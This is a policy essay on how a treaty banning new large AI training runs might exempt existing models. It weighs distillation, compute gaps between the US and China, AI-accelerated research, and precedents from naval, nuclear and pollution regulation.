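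Outsiders who can buy access to a model can distil it too, but its owner can see much more of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI's testers once recovered the hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Anthropic estimates that its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Customers who use a model for programming can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, so they can copy its coding skill more easily than its mathematical skill.

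Retraining the old model itself would bring much less under a strict treaty. The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.02 per cent of the original compute of an exempt model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. American developers now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback, and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. The cap would almost end that work on an exempt model. A newcomer could use the same allowance to add a tenth to the compute of a 10^24 FLOP model.

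The draft sets no such cap on extra inference, but newcomers could use it too. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times the efficient amount of inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which would more than cover a 500-fold difference. However, a problem that normally costs the small model one cent would then cost between $1,000 and $10,000. An intelligence agency looking for one software flaw might pay this, but no company could serve millions of customers that way. So on problems where many attempts help, the exemption gives its owner a large cost advantage, but newcomers could still reach the same ability.

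### Help with AI research

A strong model can also help its owner discover better algorithms, which the owner could then use in every permitted model it trains. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, but this describes who does the work and doesn't show that research went 26 per cent faster. Anthropic adds in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated a slowdown.

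METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has better evidence about speed. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, which implies that AI assistance alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

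These estimates are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the company's.

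Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

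OpenAI has published less. In September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

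The Indian Express reports that the speed-up in METR's work came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. If a treaty's cutoff depended on when training ended, all three would be exempt, and rivals could neither buy access to them nor learn from their answers. Public rankings would understate the advantage their owner had kept.

The owner could use this help only if the treaty still allowed some research. The benefit could be large under a treaty that limited only compute, but it would be small under the MIRI draft, which prohibits much algorithm research, if inspectors could enforce the ban. Suppose a newcomer's training methods became three times as efficient each year and the owner's improved twice as fast, becoming nine times as efficient each year. After two years, the owner could train permitted models with nine times the effective compute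 of the newcomer's, in addition to any benefit it still got from the old model. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the newcomer would copy some of the owner's methods. Epoch AI points out that ideas spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs and reconstruction from public information, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

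### A 500-fold head start

Suppose a treaty exempts a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok-3, and forbids new training above 10^24 FLOP. A newcomer could then use only one five-hundredth of the exempt model's compute, so it could not match that model until algorithms became 500 times as efficient. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, this takes log 500 / log g years, or about 5.7 years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would reduce the difference to 50-fold and the wait to about 3.6 years.

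| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Wait under a 10^24 limit | Wait under a 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 15 years | 10 years |
| Threefold | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Ninefold | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

The calculation assumes that a model's ability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that the newcomer learns of every improvement at once and has data as good as the owner's. It also assumes that the exempt model does not change after the cutoff date, which is nearly true under a 0.02 per cent allowance, and that neither side spends more on inference than the other. If the newcomer learns of improvements later or has worse data, the wait is longer, perhaps by years if the best methods are secret.

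The estimate of threefold a year may already be too low. METR found that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in compute, so something other than compute must have improved more than twice as fast as before. If the pace doubled, threefold a year would become ninefold, which would cut the wait to under three years. But Anthropic had unreleased models and a very large research budget, and a newcomer under a treaty would have neither. The Washington think tank CNAS once forecast that the cost of reaching a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. That forecast includes cheaper chips, which don't help under a limit on the number of operations.

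Distillation could also shorten the wait. If the newcomer can buy unrestricted access to the exempt model and gets the full tenfold saving, the 500-fold difference shrinks to 50-fold, and at threefold a year the wait falls from 5.7 years to 3.6. The owner can prevent this by refusing access or hiding the model's reasoning, so the same exemption could preserve a secretive company's lead two years longer than an open company's.

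Restricting algorithm research matters more than any of this. If the restriction worked completely, the newcomer would never catch up. If it slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take 15 years. A lagging state is therefore worst off under a treaty that both exempts existing models and stops algorithm research, and it would then have its strongest claim to access the exempted models or receive a share of their revenue.

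### Whether the advantage lies in the models or the chips

All this assumes that a state's advantage comes from having the better model. Several analysts in the 2026 debate over slowing AI have concluded that the number of chips a country can use matters more. Parrack (2026) defends a slowdown on that basis in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, which he calls a lead of several years, and the American lead in research at a few months.

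Parrack argues that chips matter more because compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers in parallel, though with diminishing returns. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. These figures are consistent with research speed growing with roughly the square root of compute.

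More chips also let a country run more AI. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still deploy about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half of its compute into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit).

A treaty that banned new training and exempted old models would resemble the slowdown Parrack analyses, in which frontier research slows and deployment continues. His argument suggests that an American government could accept China matching its old models, because the United States would still have far more chips to run them on. A Chinese government might gain less than it had hoped from a catch-up run. If the treaty also restricted research, the research advantage from extra chips would mostly disappear, but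 the advantage in running models would remain.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk asked how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could not follow American ones. It started from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by public release, which ChinaTalk argues understates the American lead by about two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while.

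The Institute for Progress, which ChinaTalk draws on, estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute also estimated, from scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. It suspects that the benefit of following is larger, since Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders.

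80,000 Hours gives sixteen to one as the ratio between the two countries, but that figure matches an estimate that compares groups of leading laboratories. Parrack's nine to one compares national totals. The laboratory ratio would be higher if American chips were more concentrated in a few companies. Some of the difference may also come from how the estimates treat rented, smuggled and gaming chips.

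| Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|
| One leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | About 3.5 to 1 |
| Total AI compute of the two countries (Parrack) | About 9 to 1 |
| Top US laboratories and Chinese laboratories (ChinaTalk, from the Institute for Progress) | About 16 to 1 |
| New AI compute made each year (80,000 Hours) | About 50 to 1 |

The American lead in chips will probably grow, since China depends heavily on chips it buys, rents or smuggles from abroad, and American controls can block much of that supply. The controls are much less effective at stopping China from training any one model, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out, because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips.

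The estimates in months can be used to work out how long the present gap would take to close under a treaty. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so by the institute's method each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. A gap of six and a half months is therefore about a fourfold shortage of compute. Without a limit, a developer can make up the shortage with both larger runs and better algorithms. Under a training limit only the algorithms improve, and at threefold a year they would take about 15 months to make up a fourfold shortage. Even this assumes a limit high enough for Chinese developers to repeat their largest past runs. With a limit of 10^24, they would have a much larger gap to close.

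An exemption would therefore make a short lead last longer even if it did nothing else. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published gaps, including Epoch's, use the first measure. The second is the one that matters to a lagging state deciding whether to accept an exemption, and it depends on the treaty.

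Published estimates of the gap also change quickly. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Artificial Analysis then scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, but it had just changed its tests. A July cutoff would have preserved a smaller American lead than a December cutoff.

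These gaps are far smaller than 500-fold because the Chinese models would be exempt too. The developer in the example starts from nothing, but many such developers would download an open-weight model if they had enough chips to run it.

The models matter even when the gap in chips is large. If a state has nine times its rival's chips and also a better model, the treaty would stop the rival from training a model to catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown abilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and hired researchers. A training ban would stop the supply of new American models to copy but leave the exempt ones for sale. How much China could still learn from them would depend on whether their owners kept selling access and how much of the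 models' work they hid.

### Old cars and old power stations

Economists have studied exemptions of this kind most closely in air pollution, where governments set strict limits for new cars and factories and exempted old ones. Howard Gruenspecht's *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) examined the American standards for new cars, which cut the federal limit on carbon monoxide from 7 grams a mile to 3.4 for 1981 models. Cleaner cars cost more, so some people kept driving their old cars for longer. An old car could emit many times as much as a new one, and Gruenspecht calculated that tightening the standard could therefore raise total emissions for some years before lowering them.

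Later work suggests that the effect is real but partial. In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015), Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem measured how the scrapping rate of used cars changes with their resale value. Fuel-economy standards that make new cars more expensive also raise the price of used ones, so owners scrap them later. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated that this cancels 13 to 16 per cent of the standards' expected fuel savings.

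Robert Stavins's review *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) found that rules stricter for new plants than for existing ones are common, even though economists have long criticised them for slowing the replacement of old equipment. He attributed their popularity partly to cost, since designing controls into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one, and partly to fairness to people who invested under earlier rules. Politics also plays a part, because owners and workers at existing plants can lobby, while the companies that will build future plants may not exist yet. In AI, the same imbalance would favour firms that already have a model above the limit.

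American coal power shows how long an exemption can last. Coal plants begun after August 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel, while some older, exempt plants emitted several times that. Many of the older plants were still running decades later. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 utilities and estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants had made the average plant about three years older, but did not find that this ageing significantly raised emissions.

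Models differ from cars and power stations in ways that mostly make an exemption more valuable. Weights don't wear out as cars do, so an exempt model would lose its value only if something better became lawful. A power station can supply only so much electricity, but a model's owner can copy it onto as many chips as it can get. When a treaty blocks newer models, the use of old ones could therefore grow much faster than the use of old cars did. Buyers could also still pay more for a clean car, whereas nobody could lawfully buy a new model above the limit at any price, which makes the exempt ones scarcer.

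New cars were cleaner than the old ones, so delaying their purchase defeated the purpose of the law. By contrast, a new AI model over the limit would probably be more dangerous than the old ones, and the treaty is meant to keep it from replacing them. Longer use of old models hurts competitors and customers who would like something better, but it becomes a safety problem mainly if the old models are themselves dangerous.

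One finding from the power industry applies more directly. A coal plant lost its exemption if its owner made a "major modification", and in 1999 the US government began suing utilities that it accused of rebuilding old plants without installing modern controls. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) compared plants vulnerable to such lawsuits with plants that already had the controls. Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that owners of the vulnerable plants cut capital spending, but no clear change in fuel efficiency or emissions. A treaty that ended a model's exemption after any substantial change could similarly discourage safety work, because an owner that risked losing a very profitable model would have a reason to put off retraining it, even to fix a fault.

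## How earlier treaties set cutoff dates and who gained

The American government could impose its exemptions for old cars and power stations on every owner in the country, but states negotiating a treaty have to bargain over what each may keep, and a state that dislikes the result can stay out. Naval and nuclear negotiators have bargained this way several times since 1921.

### A battleship Japan refused to scrap

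On 12 November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on limiting navies. He proposed that countries stop building capital ships, a class that included battleships, for ten years and scrap 1.8 million tons of them. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* notes that he named the ships in his speech. His plan would have scrapped every capital ship still under construction and fixed the total tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

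A navy's right to keep a ship therefore depended on whether the ship was finished. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, explains that Hughes would have left each power one battleship from after the Battle of Jutland in 1916: Hood for Britain, Maryland for the United States and Nagato for Japan. The Japanese delegation objected that Nagato's sister ship, Mutsu, was complete too. Japan's navy had commissioned her less than three weeks before the conference, and Japanese schoolchildren had given money towards her cost.

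On 13 December Hughes discussed with the British and Japanese delegates what the other powers could build if Japan kept Mutsu. He first suggested that the United States finish Colorado and Washington, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, protested that his country had no comparable ships, because its designers had drawn up Hood before Jutland. According to a press report from the next day in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had pleaded for Mutsu because of the "intense feeling" about her at home. Balfour agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same and that Japan scrapped older ships to make room.

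The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains the settlement:

| Power | Newest ships in Hughes's plan | Newest ships in the treaty | Older ships given up in exchange | Total tonnage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maryland | Maryland, Colorado, West Virginia | Delaware, North Dakota | 525,850 |
| Britain | Hood | Hood and two ships still to be built | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax, Centurion | 558,950 |
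| Japan | Nagato | Nagato, Mutsu | Settsu | 301,320 |

Mutsu weighed 33,800 tons. To balance it, the Americans finished two ships of 32,600 tons each and the British could build two of up to 35,000 tons, although the plan had been to stop building battleships. The overall ratio stayed close to Hughes's proposal, but Japan's share of the newest ships fell from one in three to two in eight.

The same could happen with training runs in progress. If China persuaded the other parties to count a nearly finished run as an existing model, the United States could demand to finish one or two of its own, and the treaty would begin with more large models than anyone had proposed.

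Japan had other reasons to sign. Its navy had calculated that it needed 70 per cent of American or British strength to win in the western Pacific, and it had to settle for 60. According to Naval Gazing, Japan accepted this in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of that region. The press report called Japan's acceptance unconditional, but Article XIX froze bases as they stood at signature, including American ones in the Philippines and Guam. Katō also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without one, Japan would have had to compete in a naval arms race with a much richer country.

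The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped new capital ships at 35,000 tons, but Britain kept the 41,200-ton Hood because it was on the list of ships each power could retain. No party could lawfully build another ship that large, and Hood was still the largest warship in service when the Second World War began. France and Italy, which had older fleets, could start replacing ships in 1927, while the leading powers generally had to wait until 1931. This small catch-up allowance was subject to the same 35,000-ton limit.

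A country could not turn an exempt ship into a new one by rebuilding it. Refits could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but they could not strengthen the side armour or add bigger guns. The treaty gave France and Italy more freedom, and it let Britain finish work already begun on the battlecruiser Renown. The MIRI draft's cap on post-training would limit upgrades to old models in much the same way, although extra post-training would be harder to detect than new armour.

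Aircraft carriers were treated more leniently because they were new and navies had few of them. The U.S. Navy's history of the treaty describes existing carriers as "experimental" and exempt from the limits, but the exemption in the treaty text is narrower. Owners could replace carriers that existed or were under construction on 12 November 1921 regardless of their age, but only within the total tonnage limit for carriers. Each power could also convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar requests from developers with half-finished models, who might offer to turn them into something the treaty allows.

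The Washington Naval Treaty gave owners six months from its entry into force to disable the ships on its scrapping list and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The 1930 London Naval Treaty (text at NavWeaps) made Japan disarm Hiyei, a battleship it had kept in 1922. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then rebuilt Hiyei and used her in the Second World War. The parties had saved a great deal of money for 14 years, but Japan could use an exempt ship again once the treaty ended because it had disarmed the ship rather than destroyed it.

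### Why the nuclear treaty says 1 January 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) identified nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date instead of listing them. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains, and must give up any nuclear weapons it has.

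The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, chose the date and put the definition in the draft they submitted on 24 August 1967. The definition stayed unchanged, according to *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who worked on the subject for decades. In the U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Washington explained to other governments that the start of 1967 seemed an appropriate line because the UN General Assembly had appealed to all states late in 1966 to do nothing that would spread nuclear weapons while negotiations continued.

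The United States and the Soviet Union published the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, January 1, 1967, nearly eight months after it had passed, so no country could qualify by testing a bomb. Any date between China's first test in October 1964 and India's in May 1974 would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states.

Negotiators also chose a criterion that outsiders could check, since a nuclear explosion is harder to hide than an untested bomb. Israel secretly became able to build a nuclear device around 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, but it had not openly tested one and so could not claim nuclear-weapon-state status. South Africa built a few devices in the 1970s and 1980s without detonating any, then dismantled them and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

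### India's refusal

India was the most important state that the NPT's cutoff date excluded from nuclear-weapon status, but its public objections hardly mentioned the date. The diplomat Azim Husain listed those objections in a top-secret note of April 1968, *NPT and Security Assurances*. They were that the treaty didn't stop the five nuclear-weapon states from making more weapons, had no firm link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful nuclear energy and imposed inspections only on states without weapons.

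Husain himself wrote that most countries did not expect the treaty to stop the five nuclear powers from producing weapons, and that India's position on the point was "purely tactical". Washington and Moscow had privately told India that they had to keep their lead over China. India had lost a war to China in 1962, so it could hardly dismiss this reason. Husain advised the government to refuse the treaty without organising opposition to it, because India did not want to offend the superpowers or lose any protection they might offer.

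A US embassy cable, *Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968), reported that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no advantage to India in signing the NPT. A year earlier, according to the Indian magazine Frontline, the head of India's atomic energy programme, Vikram Sarabhai, had told the US defence secretary that India was reluctant to give up the option of a bomb if disarmament was not the next step. In his 1968 instructions to India's UN representative, Gandhi's adviser P. N. Haksar compared the NPT to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had rejected as unequal. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, concludes that India decided against signing before the final draft appeared, partly to keep its nuclear option open.

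The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. India tested a device in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion, and tested weapons in 1998, but neither changed its status under the treaty. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that the parties would have to amend the treaty to recognise India as a nuclear power. Any of the five recognised powers could block an amendment, since it needs the approval of all five, among others. Vinod Kumar, in a chapter on India's decision, asks why India didn't test before 1967, and whether its leaders misjudged the treaty or hoped for a fairer one.

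The past date therefore prevented a rush but left India with no way to join as an equal. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2009) describes the result as a dual strategy, in which India built weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory. A lagging AI power that refused a treaty could likewise build models while criticising the treaty, and would have no duty to stop at the level of the exempt models.

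France qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date but refused to sign, saying that the draft sanctioned "the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations, according to a French embassy note that Dombey quotes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. France and China did not join until 1992.

### What the five gave in return

States without nuclear weapons asked for many concessions in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mainly gained Article IV, on civil nuclear energy, and Article VI, on disarmament. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history of the Johnson years describes how the Americans and Soviets limited both articles.

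Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty confirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to exchange information about it. The idea came from a 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, and many non-nuclear states asked for it. Italy's foreign minister went further, proposing that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material to other states below the market price and put part of the payments into a UN fund for developing countries. American officials thought this "too high a price" for getting non-nuclear states to sign, and the Soviets disliked it too.

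The five nuclear-weapon states were also exempt from the inspections that all other members had to accept. Non-nuclear states complained, and the United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to inspectors. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its own territory, and the United States concluded that a treaty with equal inspections was impossible.

Both superpowers refused to promise any specific step toward disarmament. Their August 1967 draft of the NPT mentioned it only in the preamble. Sweden publicly proposed parallel talks on a test ban and on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but told the Americans privately that the NPT need not wait for them. Italy and Japan wanted the right to leave the treaty if disarmament made no progress within five years, but the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, answered that Moscow would never accept this.

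The non-nuclear states won Article VI, which obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and on ending the arms race "at an early date" (Arms Control Association, *The NPT at 50*). The article sets no deadline and no penalty. These states also won the right to call a review conference every five years, but according to Timerbaev, the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 1995 ended without final agreement.

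In June 1968, the UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. The terms favoured states that already had nuclear weapons, but most of the states that accepted them had no bomb programme to give up, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not start one. States behind in AI would face a harder choice, because giving up large models would also mean giving up commercial products.

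### A cartel with willing customers

Political scientists have disagreed about why the NPT has lasted. Some see it as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers force everyone else to stay out of their market, and others as a grand bargain, in which other states give up the bomb in return for benefits. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combined the two views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015).

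In Coe and Vaynman's model, widespread restraint is possible only if the superpowers work together to coerce some states, because a state pressured by one superpower could otherwise turn to the other for help. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply willingly under the bargain. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to their early experience of nuclear weapons spreading, which disrupted relations within their own alliances. They documented the collusion in the negotiations and tested the model on data about how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply. They found support for the model and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

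The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history contains several examples of cooperation between the Americans and Soviets. Their delegations submitted identical drafts on the same day, at the height of the Vietnam War. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, suggested a private understanding that neither government would finish ratifying before the two had consulted about which key states were joining. The Americans spent much of their effort winning over allies, especially West Germany and Italy, which feared commercial espionage by foreign inspectors and permanent second-class status.

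India fits the model less well. Neither superpower forced it to sign, and the Soviet Union tried to win it over with a draft declaration promising action if a nuclear power attacked a non-nuclear state. Rusk did not want to risk a nuclear war with Moscow "just to have the Indians sign". The model predicts that coercion will be selective, so one uncoerced refusal doesn't refute it, but this selectivity also makes the model harder to test. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes the treaty's role in keeping the number of nuclear states low as debatable. Four states besides the five the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have nuclear weapons today.

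If Coe and Vaynman are right, an exemption for existing AI models would need to cover both American and Chinese models. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have done so. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded China, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty excluded India from the recognized nuclear powers. China would have had far more power to refuse than India did, and the United States would have had no partner in enforcing the rule.

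### The cutoff on bomb material and Pakistan's refusal

Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known together as fissile material. For decades governments have discussed a treaty that would end its production for weapons. In the usual version, states would keep what they had already made, so the treaty would closely resemble a ban on new training that exempts existing models.

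In 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a cutoff in the production of fissile material for weapons at disarmament talks, over the objections of his defence secretary. The United States had greatly expanded production in the 1950s and was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower and his secretary of state argued that a cutoff would preserve that lead, check the spread of weapons and let American inspectors into a very secretive country, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. A later US government study, the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on the Cutoff*, calculated that a quarter to a half of the 1963 stockpile would be enough for a very substantial retaliatory force, while stopping production that year would limit the Soviet Union's ability to expand its own.

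Throughout the 1960s, Moscow refused to end production with existing stocks exempt, because its stock was smaller than the American one. It proposed destroying all nuclear weapons instead. Its position changed once it had caught up and the exemption no longer put it at a disadvantage. Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) note that the two stockpiles were comparable by the 1980s, and that in 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested ending production as an early stage of disarmament.

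The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed in 1995 to negotiate a cutoff, but it works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009 for a reason similar to Moscow's. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* explains that Pakistan fears its stock of fissile material lags behind India's. A ban on new production would make the difference permanent, so Pakistan wants the treaty to deal with existing material as well.

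The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. India's advantage is larger in material that it could turn into weapons, including a large stock of plutonium from power reactors that international inspectors do not cover. Pakistan also argues that a 2008 decision to let India import uranium for civil reactors freed India's own uranium for bombs.

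In 1967 Indian officials told the Americans that a cutoff in the production of fissile material for weapons was crucial if non-nuclear states were to give up peaceful nuclear explosions. India now supports a cutoff that leaves existing stocks alone, and would benefit from it. Four of the recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, also have little to lose, since they have all announced that they stopped producing this material.

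Among these cases, the proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons is the strongest evidence against simply exempting existing AI models. The Soviet Union refused it because its stockpile was smaller than its rival's, and Pakistan refused for the same reason two generations later. The Soviet Union dropped its refusal when the gap closed. A lagging AI power might likewise accept a training ban only once it had comparable models. That need not take decades, since Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026. But Pakistan has kept producing fissile material for years without closing the gap it complains of, because India has kept producing it too.

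### Old contracts and new reactors at Chashma

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, consists of states that export nuclear technology under common rules. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a state outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear activities. Pakistan does not accept inspection of all its activities, so it does not qualify.

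Members exempted agreements and contracts made before 3 April 1992. For a state that joined later, the exemption covered whatever it had agreed to before joining, so each new member had its own cutoff date and knew it in advance.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and it signed the contract for a second in early May, a few weeks before it became a member. The two governments had discussed the project for some time, so China may not have been rushing to beat the cutoff, but the rule gave it a reason to sign before joining. Other members accepted both reactors as exempt.

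Around 2010, China's plan to build two more reactors in Pakistan, Chashma 3 and 4, became public. Each would have a capacity of about 340 megawatts. The United States said that cooperation beyond the projects exempted in 2004 needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China replied that the reactors were peaceful, open to international inspectors and consistent with its obligations. It relied on an earlier agreement with Pakistan but has not published the text, so outsiders could not check whether the agreement covered four reactors.

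The group works by consensus and has no penalties, and China did not ask for its permission. Chashma 3 began supplying electricity in 2016 and Chashma 4 in 2017. China has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi and begun a fifth at Chashma.

The objectors were in a weak position because in 2008 the United States had persuaded the group to waive the same inspection rule for India, the decision behind Pakistan's complaint about uranium. Russia had also justified selling reactors to India after 1992 by citing an agreement from 1988. The rule still had some effect, since inspectors cover the Chashma reactors. But Pakistan got reactors that the rule would have denied it, and China kept a customer.

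The wording of the exemption made this possible. The Washington treaty protected Hood by name, so nobody could claim it covered a sister ship. An old agreement to cooperate is open to interpretation, and its parties can argue that it covers new projects. An AI treaty that exempted "existing models and their updates", or any project a company had approved before the cutoff, would invite the same dispute. A company could call a far stronger successor the next version of an old model, as EU rules already let a provider treat later modifications as part of the same model. A closed list would be safer if it named each version and stated the compute used to train it.

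### How far the precedents apply to models

| Case | What was exempt | Cutoff | The state that objected most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Named ships | Opening of the conference, in effect | Japan, which won Mutsu and left in 1936 |
| NPT | The status of five states | 18 months before signature | India, which never joined |
| Fissile material cutoff | Existing stocks, in the usual version | None agreed | The Soviet Union, then Pakistan; no treaty |
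| Suppliers' rule | Earlier agreements | 1992, or the day a state joined | The United States, over Chashma |

In all four cases the states with something to keep proposed the exemption, and they usually got it because the others needed their participation. States that the exemption did not cover signed if they received something concrete, as Japan did when it kept the battleship Mutsu, or if they had little interest in what they gave up, like most members of the NPT. India and Pakistan had strong reasons to want the bomb, and general promises did not persuade them to sign. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries worked because it, too, offered something concrete.

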